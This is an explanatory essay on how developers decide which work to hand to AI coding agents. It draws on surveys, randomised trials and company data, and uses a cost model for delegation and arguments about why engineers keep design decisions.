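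The time limit accounted for most of the exclusions, so it matters whether it was reasonable. Completion times in the social media group fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, which met at about 13 minutes. The limit may have excluded some honest people who type quickly and missed some cheats who took their time. But it removed no one from the Prolific group, and the main result about autonomy held in both groups.

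Wu and colleagues asked respondents how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), and counted a 4 or 5 as high autonomy. The share of respondents giving agents high autonomy was highest for testing, at 53%, followed by documentation, at 51%. It was 39% for security and compliance and lowest for planning, at 34%.

The order is much like that in the 2025 survey, although the researchers asked different people a different question. This similarity makes it less likely that either result comes from an oddity of the sample or the wording. The results don't show whether developers had become more or less willing to let agents plan, because a favourable mention in 2025 could mean that someone liked discussing a plan with an agent, while a 4 in 2026 meant that the agent worked on the plan largely alone.

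### How much the activity explains

Respondents also differed widely in how they rated each activity. Even in testing, 12% kept agents under close supervision, and even in planning, 13% let them work independently. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between developers and how much from those between activities.

Two hypothetical developers, Ana and Ben, rate how much they trust agents with testing, documentation and planning. If Ana gives 5, 5 and 4 and Ben gives 2, 2 and 1, they agree that planning needs the most supervision, but Ana trusts agents more with everything, so nearly all the variation is between the two people. If both give 5, 5 and 1, all of it is between activities. But if Ana gives 5, 3 and 1 and Ben gives 1, 3 and 5, the two developers have the same average, and so do the three activities. Predicting a rating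 then requires knowing both the developer and the activity.

In the real ratings, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for 2.1%. Neither accounted for the remaining 70.3%. Given the sample size, the plausible range is 22.7% to 32.7% for developers and 0.4% to 4.8% for activities, so there is little doubt that the share for developers is larger. The researchers got similar shares, 29% and 2%, with a method that doesn't assume the steps from 1 to 5 are equally big.

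These percentages make the contrast look larger than it would feel in practice, because the calculation squares the distances between ratings. Measured in rating points, the typical difference between developers was about three and a half times the typical difference between activities, rather than thirteen.

The 2.1% figure is compatible with the gap of 19 percentage points between testing and planning because those are the two extremes, and the other nine activities fall between them. Even at the extremes, knowing the activity doesn't help much in predicting whether a developer gives agents high autonomy. The chance is about one in two for testing and one in three for planning. A manager would learn more by finding out how the developer usually works with agents.

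Choudhuri and colleagues found something similar at Microsoft when they asked developers how much autonomy they would accept. The category of work, the developers' feelings about each task, and traits such as their experience with AI together explained about 7% of the variation in their answers. Adding the remaining differences between individuals raised this to 49%. All the developers worked for one company, so differences between employers can't fully explain why developers disagree.

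### What a label such as "testing" hides

These results are evidence against a simple rule that developers give tests to agents and keep the planning themselves. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers choose by a task's difficulty, its risks or the effort of checking it, because Wu and colleagues asked for one rating per activity.

A test for the shop's date parser takes seconds to read, while a test for the timing fault that sells the last item in stock twice is much harder to write and judge. An engineer might let an agent write the first test unsupervised but watch every step as it writes the second. If asked about "testing" as a whole, that engineer would have to give a single number, perhaps a 3, that doesn't describe either case.

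Two developers could follow the same rule and still give different ratings. If both hand over whatever is quick to check, the one who mostly tests date parsers would give testing a 5, and the one who mostly tests payments might give it a 2. In the analysis, this would look like a difference between developers, although it comes from their tasks. A single label can also hide differences between tasks. In the 2025 counts, easy, general and complex refactoring together have 33 favourable mentions and seven unfavourable ones, even though opinion on complex refactoring was mostly negative.

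The 27.6% may also include differences between jobs. About a third of the respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and 38% worked on systems in live use. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks when working on production software for businesses, but one let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on a prototype. Many agents also apply permissions to a whole session or project, so a developer who chooses a permissive setting may give an agent the same freedom on documentation and security tasks without having thought about either.

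Some of the difference may come from how people use the scale. Wu and colleagues defined only 1 and 5, so two developers who supervise an agent equally closely could choose a 2 and a 4. Their first version of the question may have made this less likely because it described a separate role for the user at each of five levels, but they dropped it after pilot participants found it slow and difficult to answer.

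The remaining 70.3% is even harder to interpret. Part of it presumably comes from deliberate exceptions. For example, a developer may let agents test freely but supervise documentation closely because a regulator will read it. Part of it will be noise, such as a 4 from someone who might have given a 3 the next day. The researchers couldn't separate the two because each person rated each activity only once. If most of the 70.3% comes from deliberate exceptions, then the kind of task matters a great deal to individual developers, but they disagree about which kinds need close supervision.

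Other answers in the same survey suggest that developers do consider the individual task. Of the respondents, 73% said they matched the AI model to the difficulty of the task, 65% wanted an agent to stop and ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous. Tasks in any of the 11 activities can be difficult, risky or ambiguous. To test how much these factors matter, researchers would need to ask the same developers about specific tasks within each activity, some easy and some hard.

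The ratings also don't show how much work developers gave to agents. A developer who has an agent draft every plan and reviews each one line by line would give planning a 1, while a developer who hands over one plan a year and barely looks at it would give it a 5.

### When developers work without an agent

Wu and colleagues asked separately why people sometimes choose not to use an agent, and respondents could give several reasons. The most common, at 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, while 38% expected guiding and correcting the agent to take more effort than doing the work. Neither reason is specific to one kind of task. A developer who knows the code may need two minutes to write one more test beside ten similar ones, while a newcomer to the project might gladly leave it to an agent.

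Huang and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern. Using agents for tasks that a developer knew very well received four unfavourable mentions and one favourable one. One respondent preferred to make changes of a few lines by hand when they depended on deep knowledge of the subject. For unfamiliar subjects and libraries, four mentions favoured agents and two did not. These numbers are very small, but they fit what Anthropic's engineers said, that familiar work is often faster to do than to explain.

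The remaining reason, which 51% chose, was wanting to understand a problem deeply or to practise a skill. This can lead a developer to keep a task that an agent would do well and that would be easy to check. A junior engineer at the shop might write the date parser by hand to learn how programs handle dates, while a colleague who has written five of them hands it to an agent. The same person may also decide differently later, because a task that teaches something at first usually becomes tedious with repetition, and 63.5% of respondents said they used agents to get rid of tedious or repetitive work.

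## Working out whether handing over a task saves time

Developers who keep a task because they expect to be faster by hand rarely find out whether they were right, since they never see how long the agent's version would have taken. The rule of thumb at Anthropic, that checking work should take little effort compared with creating it, covers only part of the comparison. The engineer also has to explain the task, repair results that fail the check, and deal with the consequences of mistakes the check misses.

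### The cost of handing over, term by term

Suppose an engineer at the online shop needs unit tests for the function that calculates postage. Each unit test checks one small piece of code. Writing the tests by hand would take M minutes.

The engineer first spends S minutes specifying the job by naming the function, the delivery zones that matter and the place where the tests belong. The engineer then spends V minutes checking the agent's work. If every result were acceptable, handing over the job would save time whenever S + V was less than M. For a task that takes one sentence to describe, S is close to zero, so this condition is nearly the engineers' own rule.

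Some results fail the check. If this happens with probability p, and putting the work right takes R minutes, repairs add pR minutes to the average task. R may be small if a second prompt is enough, or as large as M if the engineer throws the result away and starts again. Other results are wrong but pass the check. If this happens with probability u, and each unnoticed error later costs L minutes, it adds uL to the average. Handing over therefore saves time, on average, when:

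**S + V + pR + uL < M**

Several published models contain parts of this sum. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI systems on paid professional work, adds up the AI's running time, an expert's review time and, whenever the draft isn't good enough, the expert's full time for the task. In effect, it sets R equal to M and leaves out S and uL.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much the estimated speedup depends on the assumed value of R. With GPT-5, an expert who redoes every failed draft from scratch works 1.12 times as fast as one without AI. If fixing failed drafts took no time, the figure would be 3.56. Review takes 27% as long as doing the work, so even with instant, flawless drafts the expert would work at most about 3.7 times as fast, unless review became quicker. The figure of 100 times in GDPval's announcement counted only the model's time.

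GDPval also assumes that reviewers catch every error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption, and its model is the closest to the inequality above. In the model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. The model includes the worker's effort in doing, checking and redoing the work, and the worker's losses from failure. Harder checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The inequality is a simpler version in which the amount of checking is fixed.

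### Two examples

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The data model is the plan for what the shop records about its customers, including whether it keeps one address for each customer or a dated list of addresses.

| Minutes | Unit tests | Data model |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying (S) | 5 | 40 |
| Checking (V) | 5 | 60 |
| Repairs (p × R) | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
| Unnoticed errors (u × L) | 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 600 = 120 |
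| **Total for handing over** | **15.4** | **250** |
| **By hand (M)** | **40** | **120** |

The engineer should hand over the tests, which saves about 25 minutes. Handing them over could still save time even if the estimates were well off, because checking would have to take almost half an hour to cancel out the saving.

Handing over the data model would take more than twice as long as the 120 minutes it takes by hand. If the agent's chance of failing the check fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the total would still be 226 minutes, because most of the extra time comes from errors that nobody notices. If u, the chance of such an error, also fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the total would be 118 minutes. These estimates are far too rough for a two-minute difference to show which option is faster.

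Cutting p alone would be an odd kind of improvement, because the agent would make fewer of the mistakes the engineer catches but just as many of those the engineer misses. In the original example, the agent is wrong 70% of the time and the engineer catches five in every seven errors. If a new agent is wrong only a fifth as often and the engineer still catches the same proportion of errors, p is 0.1, u is 0.04 and the total is 130 minutes, so the engineer should still do the work by hand. A better check alone isn't enough either. If the engineer caught nearly all of the old agent's errors, u would fall to 0.02, but p would rise to 0.68 because more results would need repair. The total would be 153 minutes, even if the better check took no longer.

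Specifying the task and checking the result take 100 minutes, so a perfect agent would save only 20 minutes unless the engineer trusted it enough to check less. If the engineer used the new agent and spent 20 minutes checking instead of 60, handing over the task would take 90 minutes.

All this assumes that the engineer never makes a mistake. If one in ten of the engineer's own data models had a fault that added 600 minutes of work, designing by hand would take 180 minutes on average. The original agent would still be slower, at 250 minutes, but the new one would be faster, at 130, even with the hour-long check. An engineer who counts the agent's hidden errors but not their own will keep some tasks that would be faster to hand over.

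The opposite mistake is easy to make when somebody else has to fix the errors. Suppose the engineer will leave the team before most faults in the data model appear, and so expects to spend only a tenth of the 600 minutes fixing them. If the engineer hands the task over without any check, their own expected time is 40 minutes of specifying plus 0.7 × 60, or 82 in all, which is less than doing it by hand. The company's expected total is 460 minutes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi prove that this can happen in their model without anyone being careless or overconfident. They also find that the best choice can change abruptly, so two workers with almost the same skill at checking may sensibly work in opposite ways.

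### One check for several steps

An engineer can let an agent complete several steps before checking the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating work as a sequence of steps. In the model, a person prompts and checks once per attempt, however many steps the attempt contains, and repeats the attempt until it succeeds.

Suppose a task has three steps, and each attempt takes ten minutes of prompting and checking, whether it covers one step or all three. If the agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, checking every step separately takes 33 minutes on average. Checking only at the end takes 14, even though all three steps must succeed in the same attempt. At a success rate of 50%, separate checks take 60 minutes and a single check takes 80. The single check becomes faster at about 58%. An improvement from 50% to 55% therefore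 doesn't change how the engineer should work, but a further improvement to 60% makes it worth dropping two of the three checks. This may partly explain why developers who use slightly different agents, or use them on slightly different code, can have such different habits.

In the model, a mistake in an early step shows up at the end. This is often true of code that either runs or doesn't, but less often true of design. If an agent chooses the shop's data model, builds an account page on top of it and presents only the page, the page can work even though the program throws away every old address.

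### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality leaves out enjoyment, so an engineer who gives up twenty minutes to keep an interesting task hasn't necessarily miscalculated.

It also treats each task as if it had no effect on the next. One of Anthropic's interviewees pointed out that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help with the fault but does help them understand the system. That understanding makes later checks quicker and later errors easier to spot, which may make up for the 25 minutes lost by writing the postage tests by hand.

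The inequality includes people's minutes but not the agent's. If the agent needs 20 minutes to write the tests and the engineer watches, almost all of the saving is lost. If the engineer does something else while the agent works, the engineer loses little beyond the effort of switching between tasks. An engineer can run several agents at once, but each set of tests still takes about 13 minutes to specify, check and repair, so one person can handle at most four or five sets an hour.

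Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made those time estimates, which don't measure how useful the work was.

### METR's trial in early 2025

The best-known test of whether AI saves developers time is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or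 barred AI on each task, with equal odds. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average times should reflect the effect of AI rather than the choice of tasks.

Between February and June 2025, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

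The developers were free to ignore AI even when the coin flip allowed it. A developer who always knew whether AI would save time would have used it only when it did, and could not have ended up slower on average. The 19% slowdown is therefore evidence about people's judgement as well as about the tools. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged how AI would change those times. Some found working with AI less tiring, and may have accepted losing some time in return. A few said they used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but those who reported using it as they normally would slowed down by a similar amount.

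The details fit the inequality fairly well. These developers knew their code, so M was small, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Much of their knowledge wasn't written down, which made it hard to specify a task fully. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code, so p and R were high. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting for it took 4%, so checking alone took too little time to explain the slowdown.

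One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that AI might well have slowed them down at the time, but that within months the models had improved so much that a slowdown was much harder to believe. The participant also admitted keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI, a problem that soon got worse.

### The follow-up

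METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result excludes a small slowdown.

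METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Handing over tasks like these saves the most time, so the trial missed some of the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work by hand. Developers who switched to other work while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

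*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. People report much larger gains for themselves. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, though the same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The trial and the survey covered different people in different months, and agents improved in between, so some of the gap may be real progress.

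### More code, but less extra software

Company records cover many more developers than a trial can, although early adopters of agents may differ from other developers. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026. Those who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study.

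Teams can merge more pull requests without finishing more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies up to March 2026 and compared those that adopted agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. But the number of jobs that teams completed, as recorded in their project-management software, showed no clear increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The jobs don't appear to have grown larger either.

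Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French trade article, puts the increase in review time at 49%. V in the inequality therefore has to include the time everyone spends checking the work. If an engineer skims an agent's change for five minutes and a colleague then spends 40 reviewing it, the company hasn't saved much time.

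Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 open-source developers before and after they began working with agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in projects without agents, so agents probably weren't the direct cause. Developers also wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested slightly more. A company may be stricter than a volunteer project about what it releases, which could explain why its reviewers slowed down and the volunteers didn't.

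The gain also shrinks between writing code and releasing products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It estimates that autocomplete and agents together raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. The study compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, so other changes during that year could have affected the figures. It also found more new apps in major app stores since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

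### From one task to a whole job

Agents speed up only the work that people give them. Let d be the share of a job that an engineer hands over, measured by how long it would take by hand, and let c be the cost of handing that work over as a fraction of its time by hand. The job then takes 1 − d + dc of its original time, which gives:

**speed-up = 1 / (1 − d + dc)**

For the unit tests, c is 15.4 divided by 40, or roughly 0.4. At that value, an engineer who hands over a fifth of their job works 1.14 times as fast, and one who hands over three-fifths works 1.56 times as fast. Even if delegated tasks took no time at all, the engineer who delegates a fifth would work only 1.25 times as fast, so they gain more from finding more work to hand over than from making each handover quicker. An engineer who already delegates nearly everything gains more from quicker handovers, because with c at 0.4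 even a fully delegated job goes only 2.5 times as fast.

The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies this law to the company's own engineers and names human code review as a new bottleneck.

The formula is useful for judging claims about productivity. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. If they had handed over all of that 59%, the formula implies that a handed-over task took about 0.44 times as long as doing it themselves, which is plausible. But they probably handed over only part of it, and the figures are personal estimates. Some respondents said certain kinds of work took far longer with Claude, mostly because they had to clean up its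 code or understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic also notes that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, but the company studies show that this count is only loosely related to the amount of finished software.

By March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff had risen to about four times as much output as without AI. For someone who hands over 90% of their job, the delegated work would have to take only 17% of the time it takes by hand. That is possible for some tasks, but Anthropic suspects the real gain was somewhat smaller. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

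METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output would grow if they produced eight times as much code. If coding took half of their time before AI, a standard economic model gives a factor of 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code that matters. The factor falls to around two if AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same functionality, as weak evidence from METR's first trial suggests.

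### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The speed-up formula compares two ways of doing a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the 27% of Claude-assisted work that Anthropic's staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done.

If an engineer hands over three-fifths of a job that takes 100 hours by hand, and that part takes the engineer 0.4 times as long as it would by hand, the whole job takes 64 hours. The engineer could spend the other 36 on dashboards and clean-ups that the team had never got round to. With an agent's help at the same ratio, the engineer could complete 90 hours' worth of them. That would make 190 hours' worth of work in 100 hours, a speedup of 1.9, well above the limit of 1.56 for the original job.

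Those 90 hours are worth less than the first 100, though. A dashboard that takes 300 minutes to build by hand and saves colleagues 100 minutes isn't worth building. If an agent cuts the building time to 40 minutes, the dashboard is worth building, but the gain is 60 minutes, not the 260 saved on building it. For extra work, the engineer should therefore replace M with the value of the result. Kwa suggests that much of the code people write only because AI makes it quick to produce may be worth 5–20% as much as ordinary code, and mentions a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project.

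Extra work may account for a large part of the 50% productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025. They reported using Claude for 59% of their work, and said that they would not otherwise have done 27% of that work. If these averages represent shares of output, which is a rough assumption, about 16% of everything they did was extra, and the gain on work they would have done anyway falls to about 26%.

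Some of the extra work is clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on this, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic that time, but its customers ran into far fewer errors.

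## Why engineers keep design decisions

Handing over the shop's data model was slow mainly because some design mistakes go unnoticed until they are hard to fix. That may be one reason engineers keep design work, but they give several others. They say agents lack knowledge that nobody has written down, and that a person has to answer for the result. Many enjoy design and see it as central to their job. Some want the understanding that comes from doing it, and some think agents do it badly.

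If engineers keep design work only because agents are poor designers, they will probably hand over more of it as models improve, but if they keep it because they enjoy it, better models may change little.

### One survey behind three papers

The most detailed evidence comes from a Microsoft study of 448 developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, published in July 2026. The paper gives no date for its survey, but its numbers match those of a July 2025 survey reported in an earlier paper, *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025). In both, the researchers emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. They removed 333 that were incomplete, showed suspicious patterns, failed an attention check or came from people who had never used AI tools. The 2025 paper uses the remaining 860. For the later paper, the researchers also removed 412 people whose written answers had no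 usable content, which left 448.

Both papers quote the same remark about mentoring from participant 85, so the 448 are almost certainly a subset of the 860, and the two papers aren't independent evidence. A third paper, *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), uses written answers from the same survey.

The findings describe what developers thought in July 2025. One of the two written questions was about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role "over the next 1–3 years", which runs to mid-2028. The other was about what they did not want AI to handle, and why, with no period specified. Some people probably answered that one with the tools of 2025 in mind, so those answers may have become outdated faster.

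### Turning written answers into levels of autonomy

The researchers first split each answer by task, because one person might mention both system design and project planning. For each task, they then matched what a developer wanted from AI with what the same developer refused, and treated the refusal as the upper limit on AI's role. If someone at the shop wanted AI to propose ways of storing addresses but refused to let it draw up the final design, that answer would belong at level 2, where AI only makes suggestions. If the person would let AI draw up the design but insisted on approving it, the answer would belong at level 3.

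The first matching rule in a fixed list decided the level. The rules checked, in order, for a complete refusal of AI, suggestions only, required approval, and an optional veto. Three language models from different companies applied the rules separately, and the researchers kept a label if at least two models agreed. Two researchers also classified the answers of 67 developers by hand, and agreed closely with each other and with the models. This shows that the rules were clear enough to apply consistently, although an answer of a sentence or two may not capture what a developer would accept at work.

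The result was 1,535 answers, each from one developer about one task. In 74% of them, the developer accepted level 3 at most, so nothing would take effect without a person's approval. Developers accepted up to level 4 in another 10% and level 5 in the remaining 16%. About 8% of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted them at the lower level for these percentages. Some of those answers described AI acting but didn't mention approval, so the 74% could be a few points too high.

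The median was level 3 for development, for quality and risk, and for infrastructure. It was level 2 for design and planning, meaning a typical developer wanted AI to suggest designs but not produce them.

The researchers also compared the kinds of work with a statistical model. The odds that engineers would let AI proceed without approval were 0.42 times as high for design and planning as for development (an odds ratio of 0.42). Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If engineers let AI proceed without approval in 30 out of 100 answers about development, the odds would be 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The odds for design and planning would then be 0.43 × 0.42, or about 0.18, which corresponds to about 15 answers out of 100.

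The plausible range for design, 0.31 to 0.57, leaves little doubt that developers were more protective of it. For quality and risk, which covers testing, code review and security, the odds ratio was 1.67, which would turn the 30 answers into 42. This finding is less certain because, in the raw data, 26% of answers about quality and risk went above level 3, no more than the share for all work.

### Answering for the result

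If engineers keep design work because they are accountable for it, those who feel more responsible for a task should hand less of it to agents. Engineers should also feel more responsible for design than for coding, which they hand over more readily.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work. The odds were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82) when a developer's accountability rating was one standard deviation higher. If half of the developers with an average rating would let AI produce the work, about 45% of those with the higher rating would. One developer refused to let AI "handle" any work they were accountable for, but welcomed its feedback on their designs.

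The comparison between design and coding goes the wrong way for this explanation, however. These figures from the 2025 paper give the share of developers who agreed with each description of a task:

| Description | Coding | System design | Requirements | Project planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is important | 98.0% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| I identify with it | 97.0% | 91.3% | 66.5% | 51.9% |
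| I am accountable for it | 94.9% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| It is mentally demanding | 77.1% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 79.3% |

More developers felt accountable for coding than for any of the three design and planning tasks. The odds ratio of 0.42 is already adjusted for these ratings, which should have closed much of the gap between design and development if accountability were the main reason for it. The adjustment is rough because the survey measured each feeling with a single question, but nothing in the ratings suggests that a better measure would reverse the result.

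In the same survey, developers who felt more accountable for a task used AI for it more often. They seem to have wanted a second opinion while producing the work themselves.

Perhaps developers are accountable for design in a different way than they are for code. A programmer whose code fails can point to the tests it passed, but someone who chose the wrong data model can only explain their reasons. One participant quoted in *To Copilot and Beyond* wrote that "AI should not settle the final decision" because people should be accountable for that part. A rating of how accountable someone feels wouldn't show this difference.

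### Enjoyment and professional identity

Engineers who keep design because they love it should cede the least, and the survey found some support for this. It combined enjoying a task and identifying with it in one measure, and people who scored higher were less likely to let AI cross the decision-making boundary, where approval becomes optional (odds ratio 0.78). If 26% of developers with an average score would let AI cross that boundary, about 22% of those scoring one standard deviation higher would.

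Enjoyment may explain why one engineer hands less work to AI than another, but it doesn't explain why engineers in general protect design more than code. More developers identified with coding than with system design, and barely half identified with project planning. One participant didn't want AI to write code because "that's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work".

Choudhuri and colleagues propose that accountability determines whether engineers let AI produce work, and identity determines whether they let it make decisions. The survey gives better evidence for these two effects than for the division between them. Accountability had an odds ratio of 0.91 at the decision-making boundary, and identity had one of 0.89 at the action boundary. Neither is clearly different from 1, which would mean no effect, or from the 0.82 and 0.78 found for the two proposed effects. Both feelings may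 make people a little more cautious at both boundaries.

### Hard work and design work

Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI decide, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why engineers keep design work. The odds ratio was 1.20 at the decision-making boundary, which would raise the 26% in the earlier illustration to about 30%. One developer who accepted full automation loved coding but wrote that "there is simply too much work to do".

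Developers rated system design the most demanding of the survey's 20 tasks and coding only the thirteenth, yet they handed over coding more readily than design. They must therefore have a reason for keeping design that outweighs the appeal of getting help with such demanding work.

When a team divides its work, it therefore needs to consider how hard a task is separately from whether it involves design. An engineer might gladly let an agent spend the night hunting for a bug that sometimes lets the shop sell its last item twice, since the bug is hard to find but the search involves no design choice. The same engineer might insist on deciding whether to store one address per customer or a dated list of addresses, even though that choice takes only a few minutes to understand.

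The developers who told Huang and colleagues that agents were unsuitable for complex tasks were describing how agents had performed in 2025, while respondents to the Microsoft survey also said what they wanted. The two findings are compatible, since an engineer can want to hand over a hard task but keep it because the agent fails.

The ratings and the other measured predictors account for only 7% of the variation in autonomy. Including differences between individuals in the model raises this to 49%. The extra 42 points could reflect experiences or team rules that the survey didn't measure, or how people write, since someone who adds "with my approval" to every answer will look consistently cautious.

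Even with those differences included, about half of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it is noise, but some may come from features of particular tasks that the survey didn't cover, such as how hard a mistake would be to undo.

### Mistakes that appear late and cost a lot to undo

An engineer who worries about mistakes that are hard to undo should keep any decision that is hard to reverse, whether or not it concerns design, and should be comfortable handing an agent design choices that are easy to change.

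In July 2026, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls ran a 90-minute focus group on AI agents with 22 practitioners and academics at a conference on software patterns. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports that participants agreed the amount of human oversight should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change. One participant could accept work without fully understanding it if the possible damage was limited. Another became more frightened "the closer I go to production", especially with ten million users in a database.

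Microsoft's developers also kept control of work outside design when mistakes could do immediate harm. Some refused to let AI change live systems, which is infrastructure work, without a person's permission. One developer warned that a misunderstanding in design and planning could "derail entire projects". Developers who were more comfortable with risk were more willing to give up required approval (odds ratio 1.46), a larger effect than for any of the four ratings. This fits the explanation that developers keep control where mistakes could do harm, although the survey measured general attitudes to risk, not the risk of particular decisions.

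The importance of a task didn't predict how much autonomy developers accepted. This is weak evidence against the reversibility explanation, because a mistake can matter and still be easy to reverse, like a misspelling on the shop's home page. Almost every developer also rated both coding and system design as important, and with so little variation, any effect of importance would be hard to detect.

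The focus group also has limits. Of the 18 people who filled in its questionnaire, 12 were academics, and half had no more than five years of experience in software architecture. Participants also heard each other's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 22 separate opinions would be. Still, the difficulty of reversing a decision explains more than accountability or enjoyment does, because it accounts for both why engineers keep design decisions and why they guard live systems. To test this directly, researchers could vary only that difficulty. They could ask the same engineers who should choose the format of the shop's customer records before launch, when changing it takes an hour, and two years later, when changing it means moving a million records.

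### Context that nobody has written down

If missing context is the obstacle, agents should design better with it, and experiments support this. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that comparing agents with and without architectural guidance confirmed the value of written specifications. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), an agent rebuilding existing software divided it into parts more like the original ones when given the requirements and a description of the architecture. The agent passed just as many tests without that information, so the tests alone would not have revealed the difference.

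Engineers also complain about missing context. Of the 223 Microsoft developers who wrote usable answers about design and planning, about 20% wanted a tool that could recover the reasons for past decisions. One said that a stakeholder may mention an important detail long before anyone writes the document that should contain it. Another preferred to make a change by hand if it depended on knowledge "not found within the repository".

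Writing more down should therefore help agents, but it may not persuade engineers to let agents make design decisions. Members of the focus group kept short records of design decisions and used them as agents' memory between sessions, but still broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions. No study here has tested whether engineers hand agents more design work after their team documents its designs.

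### Naur's argument that the knowledge lives in people

Some knowledge may be impossible to write down. The best-known argument for this is computer scientist Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

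Naur called this understanding a theory, using the word as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the shop's software can say which part of the business each piece of code represents and why someone wrote it that way, and can see how to fit in something new.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One team had built a compiler that worked very well, and another team wanted to extend it. The new team received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the original team, but repeatedly proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing structure and would have ruined its simplicity. The original team spotted these problems at once and found simple solutions within the structure.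 Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but so much had been added around it that it no longer served its purpose.

Naur argued that to extend a program well, a programmer has to recognise how a new demand resembles something the program already does. People can't write rules for this judgement, just as they can't for recognising a face or a tune. If the shop begins delivering to offices, somebody has to decide whether an office is just another customer address or needs its own record. Someone who knows why the address table exists may see the answer immediately.

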